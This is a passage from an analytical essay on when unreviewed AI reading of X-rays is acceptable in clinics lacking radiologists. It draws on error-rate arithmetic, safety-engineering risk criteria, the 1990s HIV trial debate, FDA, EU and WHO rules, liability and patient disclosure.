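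A small test can remove most of that danger. An outside radiologist could re-read 100 randomly chosen X-rays, and the clinic could keep the program if it had made no more than three serious errors. A program with the non-specialist's 8% error rate would fail 96% of the time, and one with a 20% error rate would almost certainly fail. A program with a 2% error rate would pass 86% of the time. Showing that an unreviewed AI matches the hospital's service is much harder because, by the rule of three, it takes more than 1,000 reads without a serious error. Clinics with weaker care therefore need less evidence to show that an AI would improve on it.

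However, this assumes that the clinic knows the non-specialist's error rate, and most clinics haven't measured it. The officer could read the same 100 X-rays before seeing the AI's answers, which would test both with little extra work. If the officer missed 3% instead of 8%, the case for the AI would be much weaker.

### The same mistake in many clinics

Fifty clinical officers make different mistakes at least sometimes, but if their clinics all install the same program, a fault in it affects all fifty at once. Researchers call this shared use of one program algorithmic monoculture, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) compares it to planting a single crop species, which raises the risk of total crop failure.

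Simpler medical software has already produced errors across many clinics. British family doctors use a formula called QRISK2 to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack or stroke. One supplier's version drew the wrong entries from patients' records. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports that the error affected about 100 patients at each of 2,600 practices. The supplier identified the fault in April 2016, but scores since 2009 may have been wrong, according to an NHS letter that Pulse Today published. If the errors were spread evenly over those years, a typical practice had little more than one a month, which would be very hard for its doctors to notice. Some scores were too high and others too low. Britain's medicines regulator judged the overall risk to these patients to be low. Doctors used the score as only part of their evaluation, whereas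 a clinic that relies on an AI's report may have little other information.

The calculation can also include the damage a bad update could do. Fifty clinics that each read 30 X-rays a night read 1,500 in total. Non-specialists would make 120 serious errors a night and the AI would make 30, so the AI would prevent 90. If a bad update raised the AI's error rate to 20%, it would make 300 serious errors a night, 180 more than the non-specialists. Each night with the bad update would cancel the benefit of two good nights. If the network took a month to notice, the extra errors would cancel two months' benefit.

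On these numbers, the AI is worth having as long as bad updates affect fewer than one night in three. But this average doesn't account for the harm from many errors happening on the same night. If the faulty program wrongly flagged half of the patients, the regional hospital could receive 750 in one night and have no room for those who were really ill. The network could limit the damage by installing each update in five clinics first. A bad update would then cause 18 extra errors a night in those clinics, while the AI would still prevent 81 in the others.

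Using several different models helps less than it seems to. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, tested groups of four models that outline organs, tumours and other features on medical images. They counted the worst third of results as failures and measured how often the models failed on the same images. On average, a group of four was equivalent to only 1.56 to 2.92 independent models, depending on the task. General-purpose models also fail together. On an X-ray with two fractures in *ClinEdge* (2026), two leading systems found both fractures, one found only the broken thigh bone, and three got the diagnosis wrong altogether.

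Human readers also share mistakes, so moving from fifty officers to one program is a smaller change than it sounds. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues compared AI models with qualified dermatologists on pictures of skin disease in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023). Within each group, members tended to be right or wrong together about the same picture, and this tendency was stronger among the dermatologists. Among the models, it was stronger for patients with darker skin, but the dermatologists showed no such difference. If a clinic's patients all belong to a group that the available programs handle badly, switching to another program may not help them.

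*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that decision-makers who share an algorithm can make worse choices overall, even when the algorithm has no fault and is more accurate for each of them alone. Its main examples are employers and lenders screening applicants. Clinics don't compete to choose the best patients, so there is little reason to expect the same effect in clinics.

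### What safety engineers would allow

Engineers have long had to decide how safe a new train, reactor or car must be. Three of their principles also apply to deploying AI, and they lead to different answers for a clinic with no radiologist.

French railways use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, or "globally at least as good"). Haugen and Rausand explain in *Risk acceptance criteria* that a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one, though it may be worse in some respects if better in others. Taken literally, this favours the AI in the clinic, where it causes 200 units of harm and the alternative causes 800. It rules out an unreviewed AI in the teaching hospital, where the alternative causes only 29.

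French regulators apply the principle less literally. STRMTG's *Guide d'application relatif au principe GAME pour les STRA* (2025), an official guide to a near-identical rule for automated road transport, requires the existing system to have run for at least two years with a good safety record, so a developer can't justify a new system by showing that it equals an unsafe one. If the clinic's present care is unsafe, the AI's developer would have to justify the system another way, such as by analysing each danger in detail. The guide also requires a separate safety analysis of every route a vehicle will travel, much as a cautious health ministry might require a test in every clinic.

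Other industries set a higher standard for new technology. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes a rule that a self-driving car should cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art car with a human driver. The medical equivalent would be to compare the AI with a well-equipped radiologist, even where none is available. *Quantitative safety goals as a basis for decision making* (Berg, 2008) reports that nuclear regulators that distinguish new plants from old ones generally expect the new ones to be about ten times safer. By that standard, the AI in the clinic would need an error rate of 0.8%, and a 2% rate would fail even though it prevented three quarters of the harm.

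The second principle, minimum endogenous mortality, sets an absolute limit. Haugen and Rausand describe its use for transport in Germany. The limit is based on the risk of death from technology, work, sport and similar causes among children aged 5 to 15, the age group with the lowest rate in developed countries. That risk is taken to be 2 in 10,000 a year, and a new system may add at most 1 in 100,000.

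Suppose everyone has one X-ray a year and 1% of uncorrected serious errors are fatal. An unreviewed AI with a 2% error rate would then cause 2 deaths per 10,000 people a year, which is 20 times the limit, while the non-specialist would cause 8. In the clinic, the AI fails if the limit applies to the deaths it causes, but passes if the limit applies to the change in deaths, because deaths fall by 6 per 10,000. The second reading makes more sense for medicine. The limit was designed for healthy passengers whom a new railway might put at risk, but the clinic's patients are already at risk from illness and poor diagnosis. In the teaching hospital, an unreviewed AI fails on both readings, since it would add 1.7 deaths per 10,000, or 17 times the limit.

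The third principle comes from ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronics in cars. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that engineers score each dangerous event on severity (up to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it could occur (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3). A high controllability score means that an ordinary driver would struggle to prevent the harm. The total determines how strict the safety requirements are. Special requirements start at a total of 7, and the highest possible total is 10.

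If a fault could kill someone in a very common situation but a driver could usually prevent the death, the scores might be 3, 4 and 1, for a total of 8. If no driver can act, controllability rises from 1 to 3 and the total rises to 10. When a manufacturer wants to approve a component on its past record, that change lowers the highest permitted rate of incidents from 100 per billion hours to 1, which makes the requirement 100 times stricter. In the harm formula, losing a reviewer who catches 90% of errors makes the requirement about seven times stricter.

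The controllability rule therefore counts against using the AI in the clinic, where nobody can reliably correct it. But ISO 26262 is a standard for building cars, and it doesn't cover what happens to people who have no car. The standard is more useful for deciding what protection the clinic needs than whether to allow the AI at all.

Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose a substitute for the missing driver. They would measure how reliably a car can switch to a backup system and reach a safe state, such as stopping at the roadside, before a fault causes harm. They also distinguish the backup a car has on paper from the one it can use in practice, since the roadside may be blocked. A clinic's backup might be a rule that any patient in severe pain goes to hospital whatever the AI reports, but the clinic can't rely on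 that rule at night if the ambulance doesn't run then.

Haugen and Rausand also describe a British rule that operators should reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, even when the risks are already tolerable. Under this rule, an AI that beats the non-specialist may still be the wrong choice if a small extra expense would make it much safer. At 189 seconds each, a remote radiologist could check a clinic's 30 daily X-rays in about an hour and a half. If the clinic could then reach its patients as easily as a hospital can, the harm would fall from 200 units to 29. A clinic that can afford the check should compare the AI alone with both the officer and the AI plus a radiologist.

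### Five settings compared

A small hospital with a remote reader falls between the teaching hospital and the clinic. If the remote radiologist makes serious errors on 2% of scans and a later check catches 73% of them, the service causes about 61 units of harm per 10,000 reads. An AI working alone would cause more than three times as much harm, and would need an error rate of 0.61% to match the remote service. The AI can still write the first report if the remote radiologist reads every scan soon afterwards. The hospital would have to measure how many of the AI's errors that radiologist catches, because a radiologist's general accuracy doesn't predict this well. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends testing clinicians and models on the same cases for this reason, and notes that tumours hard for radiologists to diagnose on mammograms are also hard for AI.

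The verdict also depends on the remote service continuing. If it closes and the hospital can't replace it, emergency doctors will have to read the scans themselves, and the hospital's situation will be much closer to the clinic's.

What patients would do without a chatbot varies from person to person. Suppose that 100 people with perforated ulcers ask a chatbot what to do, and 40 of them would have gone to hospital anyway. If the chatbot recognises half of the emergencies and everyone obeys it, 50 people go, but 20 of the 40 who would have gone stay at home. If a second chatbot recognises the same share of emergencies but never discourages anyone who already wants to be seen, all 40 go, along with half of the other 60, making 70. The second chatbot will also send more healthy people to hospital, which is acceptable where hospital is a short drive away and the illness could be fatal.

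For a litigant, the harm is usually lost money or a lost claim. A missed deadline or a signed settlement usually can't be undone, so advice that leads someone to give up a claim is more dangerous than a clumsy document that a judge will read.

The catch rates in the table are illustrative where they are numbers.

| Setting | Realistic alternative | Catch rate | Can late correction undo the harm? | Tolerable role for AI | What would change the verdict |
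|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night hospital with morning review | A trainee's read, then a senior radiologist's | About 90% | Often, but not if the condition kills within hours | Sorts the queue or writes the preliminary read, with the review kept | Proof that the AI's serious error rate is below about 0.3% |
| Small hospital with a remote reader | The remote radiologist's read | About 73% | Often, if staff can still reach the patient | Writes a first report that the remote radiologist checks the same night | The remote service closes and emergency doctors have to read the scans |
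| Clinic without a specialist | A clinical officer's own read | Close to zero | Seldom, because errors come to light late | Gives the first read after a local test, with a transfer threshold that suits the journey | The officer proves as accurate as the AI, or a remote radiologist becomes available |
| Patient alone | A web search, a relative, waiting or an ambulance | Unknown, and low when the advice is to stay at home | It depends on the illness and the delay | Explains symptoms and urges care, but doesn't talk anyone out of seeking it | Evidence of what users would have done otherwise and what happened to them |
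| Litigant alone | A self-written filing, or no claim at all | High for invented cases, low for bad advice | Often for a filing, seldom for a missed deadline or a settlement | Explains the law and drafts documents, with the user looking up every case cited | Evidence that similar people win more, or lose more, with AI than without it |

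## Whether thin oversight justifies a lower standard

By the rule in the previous section, a clinic with no specialist could accept an unreviewed AI with almost 28 times the error rate that a teaching hospital could. A health ministry that followed the rule would give poor patients software that hospitals in rich countries would refuse. The usual defence runs like this:

1. Patients in these places now get poor care or none.
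2. The AI would lower the harm they can expect.
3. Better care will not arrive soon.
4. Withholding the AI therefore harms them.

On its own, thin oversight is a reason for a higher standard, because an error that nobody catches does more harm. The argument for a lower standard depends instead on the alternative to the AI being poor. People easily confuse the two conditions because they usually occur together, but a hospital that stops using its radiologists to save money has thin oversight and a good alternative.

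### New York's public hospitals

Mitchell Katz runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. He told a forum in March 2026 that hospitals "could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if they took on the regulatory challenge. Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, which draws on Crain's New York Business, the forum's host, describes his plan for AI to read mammograms first and radiologists to check only the abnormal ones. Katz asked other hospital chiefs why they shouldn't press New York State to allow this.

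Two of them were enthusiastic. Sandra Scott, who runs One Brooklyn Health, a small hospital group with tight margins, said it would be "a game-changer". David Lubarsky of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network said that for women who aren't at high risk, his system's AI is wrong about 3 times in 10,000 when it calls a mammogram negative. That may be very good, but few women have cancer when they are screened. If 50 in 10,000 do, a program that called every mammogram negative would be wrong only 50 times in 10,000.

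Radiologists reacted angrily. Mohammed Suhail, who practises in San Diego, told Radiology Business that AI-only reads "would immediately result in patient harm and death". Doctors Council (2026), the union for doctors in Katz's hospitals, said technology should strengthen physicians' judgement, not replace it. Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings. He said radiologists' labour accounts for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget, according to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*. Replacing all of them would save less than $92 million a year, while the department expects a deficit of $1.2 billion within four years.

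Both sides have money or jobs at stake. Suhail's prediction is too sweeping for mammograms, since Europe has already certified software that clears normal ones. But Katz's patients have radiologists now, so the first premise is false for them, and the AI would have to do as well as those radiologists. Katz could argue that the savings would pay for more screening, but that works only if the hospitals spend the money that way. At the same illustrative rate, screening another 1,000 women would reach about five with cancer, which could outweigh a few extra misses among 10,000 mammograms.

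### Is there really no alternative?

A clinic that has never had a radiologist might still be able to hire one remotely. In Delve's *For AI to reshape radiology, policymakers need to act*, Khashayar Rafat Zand, who reads scans in Canada, puts the fee for a routine X-ray at about $10. At that price, a remote radiologist could read all 30 of the hypothetical clinic's nightly X-rays for about $110,000 a year, or only the one in nine that a program flagged for about $12,000. The second option wouldn't catch the program's misses, but it would spare many patients an unnecessary trip.

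Defenders of the AI can reply that money is not the only limit, because there is a worldwide shortage of radiologists. One who reads for this clinic isn't reading for another, and rich countries can outbid poor ones. The shortage is a serious problem for a whole country that wants to hire at once, but it is a weak excuse for a single clinic that has never asked for a quote.

### Does the AI work as well there?

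Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asks whether 95% accuracy is good enough for a program that detects sepsis, or 80%, or 70%. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he says (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*). The answer depends on the care the program would replace, and a program that is 80% accurate in one place may not be in another.

Rafat Zand says that ChestLink, the program certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays, detected up to 99.8% of critical findings, while radiologists detected 72% to 93%. He concludes that the choice is clear for routine cases. But ChestLink sends every X-ray it can't clear to a radiologist, so the 99.8% figure covers only part of a service that also needs radiologists, which the clinic doesn't have.

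Nicholas Okumu, a surgeon at Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi, points out that two studies of the same AI tool in Kenya had different results. In *Africa’s AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* (2026), he warns against "premature celebration", though he thinks AI could help Kenya's clinics a great deal.

A demand for local proof can also become an excuse for never deciding. A large trial in every clinic would take years, and patients would keep getting the old care meanwhile. But the small test described earlier, in which an outside radiologist re-reads 100 X-rays, would cost about $1,000 at Rafat Zand's price. A ministry that won't pay for this test has little basis for saying that the AI lowers harm.

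### Stopgaps that stay

If a ministry installs AI as a stopgap until radiologists arrive, the savings may discourage it from ever hiring them. Rafat Zand gives an example of such savings, though he uses it to argue for automation. Canada's immigration department might pay radiologists $250,000 a year to read 25,000 visa applicants' chest X-rays. He calculates that if AI cleared the normal ones, the bill could fall to about $15,000 by the third year.

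He also worries about the supply of doctors. He writes that when nurse practitioners took over routine visits in Canada, family doctors kept the difficult patients at the same pay, burnout rose, and fewer trainees chose the field. Other things may have contributed, but the same could happen in radiology if software takes the easy X-rays.

Withholding AI isn't an obvious remedy, however. AI did not cause the shortage that left Botswana's public sector with four radiologists, and many governments have neglected training for decades. Patients would suffer for the sake of political pressure that has not worked so far. It seems better to permit the AI only until a set date, so that somebody has to check again whether a radiologist has become available. Rafat Zand would also set aside a fixed share of the savings, perhaps 15%, for retraining staff. In the visa example that comes to about $35,000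 a year, which is too little to train many people, though a national programme would save more.

### Risks that rich patients are spared

Even if all three premises hold, there is something troubling about selling clinics in Botswana a program that no hospital in Boston would run without review. The reply is that patients in Botswana already bear the larger risk. If the program lowers that risk, refusing it for the sake of equality leaves them worse off and helps nobody in Boston.

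That reply is convincing, but it doesn't excuse every inequality. A company might keep its safest version for customers who pay more, even though supplying it to everyone would cost almost nothing. It might also use errors in poor clinics to improve a product it then sells mainly to rich hospitals. In both cases, patients at poor clinics may still be better off than with no AI, but they can fairly complain about how the company divides the risks and benefits.

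### The HIV trials of the 1990s

Doctors had a similar argument over trials in pregnant women with HIV. In 1994 a trial in the United States and France showed that a long course of the drug AZT cut the share of babies infected from about 25% to 8%. The treatment soon became standard care in rich countries, but it cost around $800 per mother, far beyond most poor countries' health budgets. Researchers, many of them with American government money, then tested shorter and cheaper courses in Africa, Asia and the Caribbean. In most of these trials, some women received a placebo.

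In 1997 Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of the campaign group Public Citizen condemned the trials in the New England Journal of Medicine. Marcia Angell, the journal's executive editor, compared them to the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. The critics argued that a control group should get the best proven treatment, as the Declaration of Helsinki, the main international code for medical research, then required. Women in these countries went without AZT because of its price rather than on medical advice. Researchers could have compared a short course with a longer one, as one trial in Thailand did.

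Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the two American agencies that paid for much of the work, defended it. They argued that the women on placebo were getting the normal care where they lived. They said a poor country also needed to know whether the short course was better than nothing. If a trial showed only that it was somewhat worse than the long course, the country still wouldn't know whether to buy it.

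In February 1998, a trial in Bangkok found that a short course halved infections, from about 19% of babies to 9%. The sponsors then stopped giving placebos in their other trials.

Varmus and Satcher's argument resembles the one for AI in clinics, because both compare patients' care with what they would otherwise have had. But the researchers they defended had an effective drug and withheld it from some of the women in their care. A clinic that couldn't have hired a radiologist takes nothing away from anyone by installing an AI, so the critics' most serious charge doesn't apply to it.

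In another respect, the AI is harder to defend than the HIV trials. The trials had ethics committees, an end date and researchers who counted every infected baby, and they produced an answer within a few years. An AI could read X-rays in a clinic for ten years without anyone counting the diagnoses it missed.

Later events also count against treating the third premise as permanent. In the late 1990s, a year's combination treatment for HIV cost over $10,000, and many experts thought it was out of reach for Africa. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered it for $350, and by 2010 about five million people in sub-Saharan Africa were taking it. Radiologists take years to train, so the cost of employing them won't fall in the same way, but remote reading or safer software could become much cheaper.

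### German teleradiology

German law allows a lower standard under certain conditions. *The Accuracy of On-Call CT Reporting in Teleradiology Networks* explains that the law treats remote reading of scans as an exception meant to close gaps in care. Hospitals may use it at night, on weekends and on public holidays, and need special approval to use it around the clock. The remote radiologist must be able to reach the hospital within the time emergency care requires, about 45 to 60 minutes, and must meet strict requirements for experience and qualifications.

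The conditions suggest what a similar rule for AI might contain.

| Condition in Germany | What it protects | Possible equivalent for AI in a clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Nights, weekends and holidays only, unless the authorities approve more | The hospital's reason to keep radiologists by day | The AI works alone only when no radiologist is available, even remotely |
| The reader can get there in 45 to 60 minutes | A person can take over | Staff can phone a named doctor and have a way to transfer patients at night |
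| The reader has proven qualifications | The quality of the read | The program passes a test on the clinic's own X-rays |

Germany relaxes its rule on where the radiologist sits but still requires a qualified person to read the scan. Remote reads in the German network were about as accurate as in-house ones, so patients seem to have lost little. Letting an AI work alone would be a much larger concession, because no qualified person would read the scan.

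The travel limit also shows how conditions can exclude the people who most need the exception. A clinic five hours from the nearest radiologist could not meet it, and neither could the rural American hospital that sent its overnight scans to Israel, where a rested radiologist read them during the day. A ministry that copied the German rule word for word would protect patients near cities and leave remote patients with nothing. It would do better to set conditions that serve the same purposes and that remote clinics can meet.

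### The United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows some AI to act without a clinician. In 2018 it authorised a program, then called IDx-DR, that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. Staff in an ordinary doctor's office can use it without an eye specialist to interpret the result. But it looks for one slowly developing disease in people already diagnosed with diabetes, and it refers them to a specialist if it finds anything.

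A program that writes a whole report is further from approval. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that by September 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI, but none that used generative AI, which produces text or images. However, *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, says the FDA cleared a product with a language model in December 2025 for a narrow use under a clinician's supervision. Aidoc's First Read, which drafts X-ray reports, has the FDA's "breakthrough" status, but a radiologist still gives the reports final approval, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

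The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI would rate each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. In two examples from Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), AI that acts on its own would carry less risk when prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection than when ordering clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

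The FDA is also considering a higher risk rating for some outputs that users can't verify. Innolitics reads the paper as extending this to tools for patients, who can't check the answers. This would raise the standard where oversight is thin, not relax it. The higher rating makes sense as a measure of danger, but it doesn't account for how badly these users would fare without the tool.

The agency also has to decide what to compare AI with. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options, a panel of qualified clinicians and "a median clinician in practice". Neither is the realistic alternative to AI in a clinic without a specialist. If the median radiologist makes serious errors on 2% of X-rays, an AI program on 4%, and the clinic's non-specialist on 8%, the program would fail a comparison with the radiologist even though it would halve the clinic's serious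 errors.

Another idea in the paper is to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The monitoring could include repeated tests, clinicians' reviews of a sample of outputs and checks for drift, all of which a teaching hospital could do. Patients at a clinic with no expert would face the extra uncertainty immediately, but they would get the monitoring only if the FDA made someone else pay for it.

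None of this is policy yet. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes itself as a request for comments, and the comment period closed on October 19. The law firm Covington thinks formal rules could be months or years away (*FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). Meanwhile, states are writing their own. Tanner reports that from January through July 2026, 22 states passed 33 laws on AI in health care. Utah has gone further than most with its pilot of AI prescription renewals.

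### Europe and the World Health Organization

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, overrule an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

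The Act does not require a person to approve every output, and the amount of oversight needed depends on the risk and the setting. Software that clears normal mammograms could therefore comply if radiologists monitor it and can switch it off. A clinic where nobody can judge its software's answers would have more trouble complying, because the power to overrule them would protect few patients.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that came into force in July 2026 delayed them, and Cooley gives the new date for AI in medical devices as August 2, 2028, a year later than planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* shows that the delay covers the sections of the Act that contain both articles. The European Commission may also limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already has similar ones, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification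 regulation under Omnibus VII*. Until 2028, hospitals can buy certified autonomous products under medical device law alone.

The World Health Organization (WHO) has no power to enforce its guidance, but countries without a strong regulator often rely on it. Its 2021 guidance on the ethics of AI says that humans should remain in control of health systems and medical decisions. In the same year, the WHO accepted software in place of human readers to screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. These positions are consistent if control means that people choose the program, set its threshold and check its overall results, without looking at each X-ray. The ethics guidance also warns that systems built mainly on data from rich countries may perform worse elsewhere, which is a reason to test the program locally first.

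### Who is liable when no expert saw the case

A patient can sue a radiologist who misses a hole in the gut, and a court will ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it. If a program misses the hole and no radiologist looked at the image, there is no radiologist to hold to that standard. The patient could try to blame the developer, the clinic or the officer who relied on the report.

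The officer is the easiest person to blame when the program makes a mistake, but deserves it least. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. An officer who can't tell escaped air from a stomach bubble shouldn't become responsible for the program's mistake by clicking "accept".

Developers know the most about their programs, and American doctors' and hospitals' groups want them to bear the responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that these groups told the FDA in October that developers are best equipped to evaluate the tools. The groups have an obvious interest in saying so, but they are largely right about programs that read images without a doctor. The company behind IDx-DR has accepted liability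 for its program's diagnoses, so the idea is workable.

Developers can't control everything, though. If the program is sound but the clinic's X-ray machine is broken, or nobody phones a patient after a correction, the clinic should be responsible. A government that approves the AI for places with no expert review should also share the cost when patients are hurt.

European law is shifting more liability to developers. A revised directive on product liability treats software as a product, so an injured person needs to show that the software was defective but not that the company was careless. The directive is due to cover products that go on sale after December 9, 2026.

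Liability rules don't help patients who never learn of an error. Someone whose X-ray the program wrongly called normal has no reason to sue unless an expert later looks at it, and no expert does in the clinic. The threat of lawsuits therefore puts the least pressure on developers where checking is weakest. WHO has suggested that governments consider compensation funds that pay injured patients without proof of fault. Finding many of these patients would still require an audit of a sample of cases.

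### What patients should be told

A patient should know if no doctor has looked at the scan. California already has a similar rule for messages. A health facility that uses generative AI to write to patients about their clinical condition must say so in the message and explain how to reach a human, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) includes rules on patient consent among the state laws that hospitals now have to follow.

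A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" is not enough. The FDA's paper treats a chatbot's firm instruction as an instruction even if those words follow it, and they are useless in a clinic with no doctor. The officer could instead say, for example: "A computer read your X-ray and found nothing wrong. No doctor has checked it, and the computer sometimes misses serious problems. If the pain gets worse or your belly goes hard, go to the hospital tonight, even though the result was normal." If the clinic has tested the program, the officer can add how often it misses something.

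This is partly a matter of respect, but it could also prevent harm. In the earlier example, an officer who asked doubtful patients to come back cut the AI's harm from 200 units to 120. A patient who knows what to watch for may prevent some of the same harm.

Consent is a weaker protection. A patient who can choose only between the AI and nothing will nearly always accept the AI, so acceptance doesn't show that the program is good enough. Patients may also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. In 1997 The New York Times interviewed women in the HIV trial in Ivory Coast, and some did not realize they might be taking a placebo. The ministry should therefore consult people who use the clinics and decide whether the program is acceptable before any patient is asked to consent.

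The man with the hole in his gut is in too much pain to weigh error rates, so the officer can treat him first. But before the man is discharged, the officer should tell him or his family that only a computer has read his X-ray.
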